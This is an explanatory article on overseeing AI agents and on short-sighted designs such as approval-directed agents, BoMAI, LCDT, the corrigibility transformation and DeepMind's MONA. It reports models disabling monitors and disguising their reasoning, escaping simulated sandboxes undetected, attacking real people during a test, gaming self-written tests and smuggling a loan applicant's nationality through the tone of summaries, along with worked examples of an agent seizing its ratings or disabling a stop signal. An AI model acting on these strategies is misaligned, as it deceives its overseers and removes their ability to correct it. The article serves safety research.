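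That result complicates the case for short steps. A small decision needs so little reasoning that a monitor has little to read, whereas a model working out a long plan has to reason more and is more likely to write some of it down. But once an agent has settled on a distant aim, it doesn't have to repeat it at every step, so an engineer who reads only the latest reasoning may find no mention of it.

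Newer models write down less of their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could probably also plan several steps ahead without writing them down, although solving a maths problem isn't the same as planning a migration.

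Models have also gained more control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

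OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better-trained base models and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over its written reasoning. They describe measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives more direct evidence that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

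AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions, by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version had its safeguards turned off, and these figures leave out the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. It escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. So a harmful strategy that takes many steps may give an overseer more chances to notice it, if the overseer looks at the steps together.

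A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being watched. In 96% of runs in another AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An engineer who approves a model's plans during testing therefore can't assume it will make similar plans afterwards.

Written reasoning can be misleading even when there is plenty of it. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had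 made an honest mistake.

Asking the model questions can help. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI followed up a model's response with questions such as whether it had done "something sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its answer. An overseer could similarly ask the migrating agent what it expects to use the administrator account for later.

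An engineer should take it seriously if an agent writes that it is preparing for something next month, but the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that the agent has no such aim. That evidence is getting weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Choosing what to review

Different oversight tasks call for different choices.

| Oversight task | What helps most | Reason |
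|---|---|---|
| Catching mistakes that appear only in results | Short commitment | The agent can correct its plan after each result. |
| Blocking a single dangerous command | Automated review of each step | People's attention fades over many prompts. |
| Finding harm that builds up | Explicit long plan | The reviewer sees the commands together. |
| Detecting unauthorised departures | Explicit long plan | The harness can compare each command with the plan. |
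| Guarding against hidden instructions | Plan fixed in advance | Untrusted text can't add an action. |
| Working out why the agent acts | Short span of concern | Fewer purposes are possible. Neither $k$ nor a written plan settles the question. |

An engineer can combine a long plan with short commitments in the same job. The agent can write a full plan for approval, carry it out one command at a time and pause whenever it needs to depart from the plan. An automated reviewer can check each command against the plan and everything the agent has done so far. In the migration, the engineer would read the original plan and the revised plan after the sixth batch fails, and could look at each batch's results before the agent starts the next.

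## Proposals for building short-sighted agents

A short span of concern, $H$, would give an overseer fewer possible purposes to check for behind each command, but setting $\gamma = 0$ isn't enough to make an agent useful. An agent that cares only about the present step's reward will skip the backup unless that reward already accounts for the backup's later benefit. Proposals for short-sighted agents differ mainly in where this information about the future comes from.

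### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2014 that an agent should take whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\text{approval}_t(a)\right]$$

The agent optimizes only the rating of its current action, so $H = 1$. The engineer can still consider the whole migration when rating an action, and would approve of a backup because of what might go wrong next week.

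Christiano worried mainly about mistakes in an agent's goal. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and block its correction. An approval-directed agent would do either only if it expected the engineer to approve. If a bored engineer rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work, and the engineer would probably notice. Christiano later used the term "act-based" on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, to cover approval-directed agents, imitators and other agents that serve a user's short-term preferences.

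The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates turning back from a sound bridge 0.995, turning back has a slightly higher expected rating than crossing, so the agent turns back.

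An agent might also take control of the ratings. Suppose it can do nothing or take over the engineer's account, with these results:

| Action | Engineer's rating | Rating entered after a takeover |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Take over | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises its next reward takes over even at $H = 1$, because taking over earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0.8. Christiano's agent judges both actions by the ratings of whoever it expects to be in charge. If it puts the chance of a takeover at $p$, doing nothing is worth $0.8(1-p)$ and taking over is worth $0.1(1-p) + p$. It takes over only if $p$ is above about 41%, so an agent that expects to behave well will do so, but one that expects a takeover can make its prediction come true. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* avoids this by defining the rating as what the overseer would say if someone asked about the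 action instead of the agent taking it, a situation in which the takeover never happens.

The obvious drawback is that the agent can't be much better than its overseer. An approval-directed chess program plays moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano proposes to address this by bootstrapping, where the overseer can consult the agent while rating its actions. A weaker system that thinks for a long time may be able to oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then help oversee the next.

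The overseer also has to recognize bad proposals. If the agent searches through enough proposals, it may find one whose description misleads the overseer into approving it. Christiano responds that the overseer should be smarter than the process that generates the proposals, but this becomes harder to guarantee as agents improve.

### Imitating a person

A myopic imitator tries to produce the output that a person would produce in its place. It has to be short-sighted, or it might imitate badly now to make its later work easier. For example, if the person can ask it for help, it could give blank answers today to make the person's future work simpler and easier to predict. Hubinger and Xu caution that even a short-sighted imitator could be unsafe if it imitates a safe person imperfectly.

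Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021, posted as evhub) defines this kind of myopia as having a goal that concerns only the agent's own output, not what the output causes. An imitator with such a goal may think years ahead, because the person it imitates would, but only to work out what that person would do. So $n$ can be large while $H$ is 1. Hubinger wants to remove the incentive to deceive, since the imitator gains nothing from creating a false impression for a later benefit. The design also has to rule out cooperation between time steps.

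One person's abilities are limited, so Hubinger's standard target is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person can ask questions of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If everyone asks ten questions and there are five levels below the first person, a single answer takes 111,111 people. Nobody could run that directly, but a model might learn to predict the answer.

Yudkowsky objected that the far-sightedness has only moved to another part of the process. If a system designs tiny machines that have to work together for days, something in the process must have reasoned about those days, whatever the system's official goal. Another commenter, dxu, argued that a faithful copy of a process that would deceive people will deceive them too, while an unfaithful copy may lose the planning ability that made the process worth imitating.

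Hubinger agreed that the imitator would reason about distant consequences and that imitating a deceptive process produces deception, and proposed imitating something that isn't deceptive. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but the safety argument then depends mostly on the choice of target. Hubinger also suspects that HCH isn't capable enough for the most ambitious tasks. A stronger objective might be, for example, to find the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgement with the evidence.

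### An episode in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short span with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. At step $j$ of an episode lasting $m$ steps, it maximises

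$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{j'}\right]$$

This span has a fixed end, unlike the moving window of Holtman's agent. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0.

The design is meant to stop an agent from seizing power to control its own rewards. Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received every reward it cares about, so taking over the outside world cannot increase those rewards.

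Inside the room, the agent can still have bad incentives. It gets no more reward once the door opens, so it has a reason to keep the operator talking, although the episode also has a time limit. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error. For example, the operators could use a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal.

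Cohen and colleagues point out a more serious problem with their own proposal. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and someone could change them after the episode ends. The agent might believe that its reward is either the number the operator enters or the number the memory eventually contains. Both beliefs fit its experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If it holds the second belief, the agent might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the stored numbers.

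The proposed solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to track both those events and the room during the episode. The harmless model can track outside events after the episode ends, when memory is unlimited.

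Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is only loosely related to it: successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments. The result also doesn't cover what the agent does before it settles on harmless models.

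*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proves that its agent, BoMAI, eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. The mentor steps in less and less often as the agent has less to learn. But nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of hypotheses. The practical lesson is that a fixed deadline works best if the agent's actions can't affect the outside world until the deadline passes.

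### Assuming no influence over other agents

An ordinary agent can act on the world now to change what people do later. Hubinger and Shimi (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a rule that leaves such effects out of its calculations. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Causal decision theory picks the action with the best expected effects, and LCDT modifies it as follows:

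1. The agent starts with a causal diagram of the world in which some points are labelled as agents' decisions.
2. It finds every path from its present action to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link.
3. It gives those decisions fixed probabilities that its present action can't change.
4. It picks the action with the best expected result in the altered diagram.

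One test problem shows how LCDT differs from causal decision theory. An agent earns 1 for matching a person's choice in each of the first three rounds and 10 for matching it in the fourth. If the agent gets the first three rounds wrong, the person copies it in the fourth. Otherwise, the person picks one of two options at random. Honest imitation earns $3 + 0.5 \times 10 = 8$ on average, but deliberate failure in the first three rounds earns 10, so a causal decision theorist fails on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that its early choices can't affect the person's last one, so it matches in the first three rounds.

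In another problem, an agent would gain by misbehaving but doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer would catch it. An ordinary agent sometimes behaves well so that it can misbehave later for a larger reward. An LCDT agent always misbehaves right away. The designers want this because it lets them see the bad goal during training.

LCDT wouldn't stop the migrating agent from disabling its stop signal. The agent would treat the engineer's 20% chance of sending a stop as fixed, so it would have no reason to talk the engineer out of it. But disabling the signal changes the outcome through a computer program, without influencing anyone's decision. If the agent also expects to keep copying, carrying on is still worth 80 and disabling the signal is worth 99. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge this kind of gap, noting that an LCDT agent might start building a paperclip factory if it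 expects its later self to continue the work.

The rule also makes an agent much less useful. The agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, and if a person supplies its rewards, it assumes that its actions can't affect those rewards. Hubinger and Shimi would therefore use it to simulate something like HCH, which doesn't require it to influence anyone. The rule's protection depends on how agents are labelled, and it disappears if the diagram represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of which counts as an agent. Holtman, in a comment on the LCDT post, concluded that the rule could suppress some deception but, like a short time limit or steep discounting, was not a complete solution.

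### One subtask at a time

Yudkowsky includes myopia in his list of corrigibility principles as a way to divide up work. He proposes that the system should think about one subtask at a time, and that each subtask should end in a compact result that someone can check before the next begins.

For the migration, the first subtask might end when the engineer has restored the backup on a test machine. The second might end when the new database's record counts and a sample of its dates match those in the old one. If the only goal of the system working on the backup is the backup itself, it has no reason to create an administrator account for next week's switchover.

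A subtask of twenty batches is still long enough for an agent to benefit from disabling a stop signal. Yudkowsky's objection to Hubinger also applies here, because someone has to think far ahead to choose subtasks that add up to a successful migration. If people choose them, they can at least read the long-range plan, but if a second AI does, it needs oversight too. Some jobs are also hard to divide, and a compact hand-over can leave out an important detail, such as a wrong date in a record that nobody sampled.

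### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts from almost any far-sighted goal and turns it into a one-step goal that favours accepting updates, including shutdown. The transformation has four parts:

1. The agent gets an option to refuse updates at no cost, so it no longer needs costly ways to prevent them.
2. It estimates how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused updates.
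3. It receives that estimate as an immediate reward whether it accepts or refuses, and its discount factor is 0.
4. It receives a small bonus, $\delta$, for choosing to accept.

If $Q_G$ is the expected value of an action under the original goal, the new reward is

$$R_C = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{accept}]$$

where the last symbol is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses. The table applies this to the migrating agent, assuming that it chooses at the start whether to accept a stop at any point.

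| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry on and refuse a stop | 100 | 100 |
| Carry on and accept a stop | 80 | $100 + \delta$ |
| Disable the signal and refuse a stop | 99 | 99 |
| Disable the signal and accept a stop | 99 | $99 + \delta$ |

The agent's best choice is now to carry on and accept a stop if one arrives. It has no reason to provoke a stop, because it gets the bonus either way. But if disabling the signal didn't reduce its reward at all, the agent would be indifferent between disabling the signal and leaving it alone. Hudson therefore advises designing update channels so that disrupting them reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

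The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so changing its own goal or the reward calculation comes too late to increase that reward. Hudson extends the method to helpers by letting the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalising it for creating helpers that resist correction. That requires a list of the actions that would create such helpers.

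The information about the future comes from the AI itself, whereas MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, rewards an agent according to a human's forecast of an action's value. Hudson's agent can therefore use strategies no person would have thought of, but nobody has to understand a strategy before the agent gets credit for it. If the original goal is harmful, the transformed agent pursues it just as competently until someone sends an update. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage could happen before then and suggests adding incentives for caution.

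Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat. When the instructions said they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. When the instructions described the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, as the original goal encouraged. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what training on the transformed goal would do.

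Smaller experiments did involve training. In a grid world with one official and one unofficial shutdown channel, the transformed agent usually disabled only the unofficial one, while agents trained in other ways almost never did this. In another experiment, an agent picked fruit and was updated if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. Large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well overall as the transformation, but they often led the agent to ignore ripe fruit next to it and look for supervised fruit.

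### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training an agent on one-step rewards doesn't make it safer if a far-sighted overseer supplies the rewards. For the agent to be useful, the overseer's approval $M(s, a)$ has to reflect an action's consequences many steps later. An agent that learns to predict this approval may well learn to plan ahead, just as it would if rewarded directly for those consequences.

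Ngo supports this with an equivalence. Any approval function gives the same best actions as ordinary far-sighted training on the reward

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

Suppose the engineer judges actions only by how likely they are to finish the migration, and predicts perfectly. The engineer's approval is 80 for carrying on and 99 for disabling the signal, so the one-step agent disables the signal, as the far-sighted agent did. Without discounting, the best approval available at the next step is 80 if the signal works and 100 if it doesn't. Subtracting these gives equivalent rewards of $80 - 80 = 0$ for carrying on and $99 - 100 = -1$ for disabling the signal, the same rewards that gave the far-sighted agent its reason to resist.

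If the engineer disapproves of disabling the signal and rates it 0, the one-step agent leaves the signal alone. But an ordinary agent trained on the equivalent far-sighted reward, $0 - 100 = -100$, would also leave it alone. In both cases, safety depends on the engineer recognising the danger.

Ngo also thinks rating actions in advance is difficult. Anyone can tell whether a Go program won, but rating each move well requires understanding the game better than the program does. Similarly, a speech is easier to judge once the audience has reacted. An overseer could wait for the results before rating each action, which Ngo calls semi-myopia, but then the agent has more opportunity to influence the ratings.

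Even an overseer who doesn't wait may be manipulated. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may persuade the overseer to rate the first paragraph more highly. A less detailed prediction might avoid this, but the overseer then couldn't judge work that depends on detail, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before its launch.

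The equivalence fails if an agent can tamper with its rewards. A far-sighted agent would act to create opportunities to tamper, while a one-step agent would tamper only when an opportunity arose. Ngo accepts this but doubts that it matters much. With basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to discover tampering by accident during training, so one that does tamper probably already had goals that favoured it.

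Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that one-step training needn't produce a short-sighted agent, but thought that mistakes in approval were less dangerous than mistakes in reward. In one experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that a person rating its actions wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person could equally well have withheld the reward. Shah thought that people are better at judging actions than at writing rewards, and that an overseer with AI assistance could be more capable than the agent it trains.

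Hubinger objected that the argument does not apply to imitation, because an imitator's actions are rated only on how closely they match the person's, not on their consequences. Ngo thought this reasonable but doubted that imitators could compete with other systems.

The equivalence shows that one-step training is no safer in principle when the overseer scores actions purely by their expected results. In practice, people may still make less dangerous mistakes when approving actions than when specifying rewards. An engineer who sees a command to disable a stop signal can reject it without having thought of it beforehand, whereas someone writing a reward function has to anticipate it. That advantage is much smaller for a command that looks harmless, such as creating a second administrator account.

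### Which horizon each design shortens

The table uses the usual form of each proposal.

| Design | Commitment, $k$ | Lookahead, $n$ | Concern, $H$ | Training, $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Usually 1 | No limit | 1, though the overseer may look far ahead | 1 |
| Myopic imitator | No limit | No limit | 1 | 1 |
| Boxed episodic agent | Chooses a policy for the whole episode, but reacts at each step | To the end of the episode | To the end of the episode | Doesn't apply, because it learns a model of the world and plans with it |
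| LCDT | No limit | No limit | No limit, but ignores effects through agents' decisions | Not specified |
| One subtask at a time | No limit | To the end of the subtask | To the end of the subtask | Not specified |
| Corrigibility transformation | Usually 1 | No limit | 1, though the reward includes the original goal's long-run value | 1 for choosing actions, but the value estimates need a long $T$ |

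A myopic imitator could still produce thirty commands as a single output, so an engineer who wants the agent to read new messages promptly would usually have to limit $k$ separately.

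## Training on one step at a time with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of an approval-directed agent into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), and tested it on language models at Google DeepMind. Training reinforces each action using only the reward for that step, so the training horizon $T$ is 1, but the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The method doesn't fix the commitment length $k$ or the lookahead depth $n$, and it doesn't guarantee a short span of concern, $H$.

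### Hacking that takes more than one step

An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly by doing something its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Suppose the migrating agent earns 100 if a checking script finds no errors at the end, and the agent writes that script itself in an early step. It could write a script that only counts records and then copy the records carelessly. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking because the strategy needs at least two steps. Here, the weak script earns nothing by itself, and a careless copy would fail a thorough script.

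Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, but they can only do that if they notice the hacking. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Winning at Go is easy to define, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward contains mistakes, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake, and an overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA is meant to keep agents from learning such strategies, including ones the overseer would never have detected.

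### The training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, up to the end of the task. One-step training keeps only $r_t$. MONA then adds approval:

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the action and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

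Suppose the agent passes a thorough checking script 60% of the time and a weak one every time. The overseer gives a rating of 8 for writing the thorough script and 3 for writing the weak one. There is no discounting.

| | Thorough script | Weak script |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 8 | 3 |
| Expected later reward | 60 | 100 |
| Ordinary objective without approval | 60 | 100 |
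| Ordinary objective with approval | 68 | 103 |
| One-step objective without approval | 0 | 0 |
| MONA objective | 8 | 3 |

Adding approval to ordinary training doesn't help here, because the later reward outweighs it. Most process supervision also scores individual steps, but unlike MONA, it lets later rewards reinforce earlier actions. With MONA, the overseer doesn't have to realise that the weak script is a trick, because the agent would have no reason to prefer that script if both had the same rating.

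In practice, developers let the agent attempt the whole task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and then update the model as usual. Approval can come from a formula, human ratings or an AI reviewer. It can also come from a long research project, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. The approval shouldn't depend on what happened after the action.

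### What the theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 in Farquhar and colleagues' paper concerns which quantities the agent could benefit from controlling. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its objective.

In ordinary training, an action affects every state that follows, and the rewards in all of those states count. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step to the end. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present step's reward, the approval for that step and the state they depend on, so it gains nothing by making next week's check easier to pass.

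The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, for example by describing the weak script as thorough. The theorem also relies on the diagram's assumption that later events do not affect the approval. Finally, the theorem describes the training objective, and the trained model may have learned something else.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove two results about usefulness, assuming perfect optimisation. If approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action at every step and the expert might not. If approval equals the later reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. The second result also means that MONA can learn the same hack as ordinary training. This would happen in the script example if approval perfectly forecast the final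 reward, giving approvals of 60 and 100.

### Writing tests, then code

Both of the main language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same step rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first step.

In the coding experiment, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem well. The agent then writes the program and earns a reward for the share of its tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They believe this prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

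Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In one problem, the task was to write a program that sorts a list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it. Both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

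### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. Another model penalises the summary for any reference to the applicant's nationality. The reward for the decision is 1 if it matches the label and -1 if it doesn't.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that comparing income with expenses predicts the label 70% of the time. Nationality predicts it every time, since all Welsh applicants are labelled "accept" and all English ones "reject". An agent that doesn't use nationality can get an average reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

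The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored well above that. Neither received more than a negligible penalty from the monitor. As a check, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and left everything else, including the label, unchanged. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

The ordinary agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, the applicant earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113. The summary presented these figures favourably when the applicant was Welsh but, when she was English, warned that they left "very little disposable income". An overseer who read either summary alone would probably have found it reasonable.

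The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were similar. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of a similar loan task, also found that a model trained to decide by attributes such as nationality or gender rarely gave them as reasons.

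Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the two steps were working together by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy turned them into decisions nearly as well as the agent did, so the agent was mostly exploiting the way the model already responded to tone. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to write summaries that it could decode better than the copy could.

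### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, so the agent should get only one box in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

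Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended route earns $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$ and the hack earns $2 - 0.20 = 1.80$, so an agent that counts reward over the whole episode prefers the hack. An agent that counts reward over only the next ten steps prefers the intended route if the hack brings no reward in that time.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon $T$ from 1 step to the full 50. They based the approval on how well each situation would turn out for an agent that always pushes in exactly one box. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at $T = 1$, and hacking became more common as $T$ grew. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

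They then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The agent needed a longer $T$ to do the task well when the approval was noisier, but even with a lot of noise, some value of $T$ gave good performance without hacking. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval did.

The longest safe $T$ depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and $T$ could be longer without causing hacking when it needed more boxes. A designer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes. The limit on $H$ in the stop-button example had the same problem, because it depended on the easiest way to block a stop.

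MONA can also undo hacking that an agent has already learned. A neural network that always blocked the camera at the start of training learned the intended behaviour with MONA in about as many training steps as a new network needed.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might try to improve approval by finding out what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed. That model decided on the loan, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone.

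Suppose the frozen model decides correctly 70% of the time with a neutral summary and 90% of the time with a slanted one. The approvals are $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so even an agent that maximises only its present reward learns to slant its summaries. The agent no longer gains by cooperating with its later self, but it gains just as much by influencing the frozen model. A human overseer who judged the summary on its merits would have no reason to rate the slanted version higher.

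Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well without revealing that it is a hack |
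| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation and uses the score | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulation can't reproduce |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality and uses the score | The same as ordinary training |

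They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and say their main experiments used this kind of approval. The ranking hasn't been tested in a realistic setting.

### Replacing the ideal overseer

The Camera Dropbox approval came from an ideal policy that no real overseer would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned overseer replaces that policy.

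Heath first checked the original result using data that the DeepMind team had released. With ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so this check confirms only what the released data contain.

Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that a move was part of intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. Heath used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in about 88%.

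This is hard to interpret because training was so short. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, and none of Heath's agents trained for more than 3,072, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most settings also had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started blocking the camera.

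### Limits and costs

MONA doesn't prevent hacking within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. In the migration, the agent could fit both parts of the hack into one step by writing the checking script and copying the records in one long command. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. They argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, but for a very capable agent the steps might have to be very short.

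MONA also does not guarantee anything about goals that a model acquires in other ways. If developers have given a model a lasting character, it may pursue hacks that this training never rewarded. OpenAI describes a related problem called reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. The model may pursue high ratings for their own sake or to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification. A model with such an aim could plan beyond the current step even if MONA gave it no reason to.

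An agent can also carry out a multi-step hack if each step happens to look good at the time. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but because it can happen, they can't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks. Longer horizons don't always earn more reward. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that maximizes reward over one step at a time earns 91 in total, while an agent that maximizes it over two steps earns $-91$.

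The main drawback is that the agent is unlikely to learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts would have given it a low rating. A MONA agent will also usually score lower on the reward its developers measure, so they may think it is worse even when it does better by the standard they really care about, as it did in the coding task.

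The researchers also designed the environments in these experiments to bring out multi-step hacking. In another environment, reported only in an appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under that training, the agents tried several forms of collusion but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Training with a long horizon therefore doesn't always lead to multi-step hacking, and MONA is less useful when it doesn't.

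### Since early 2025

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

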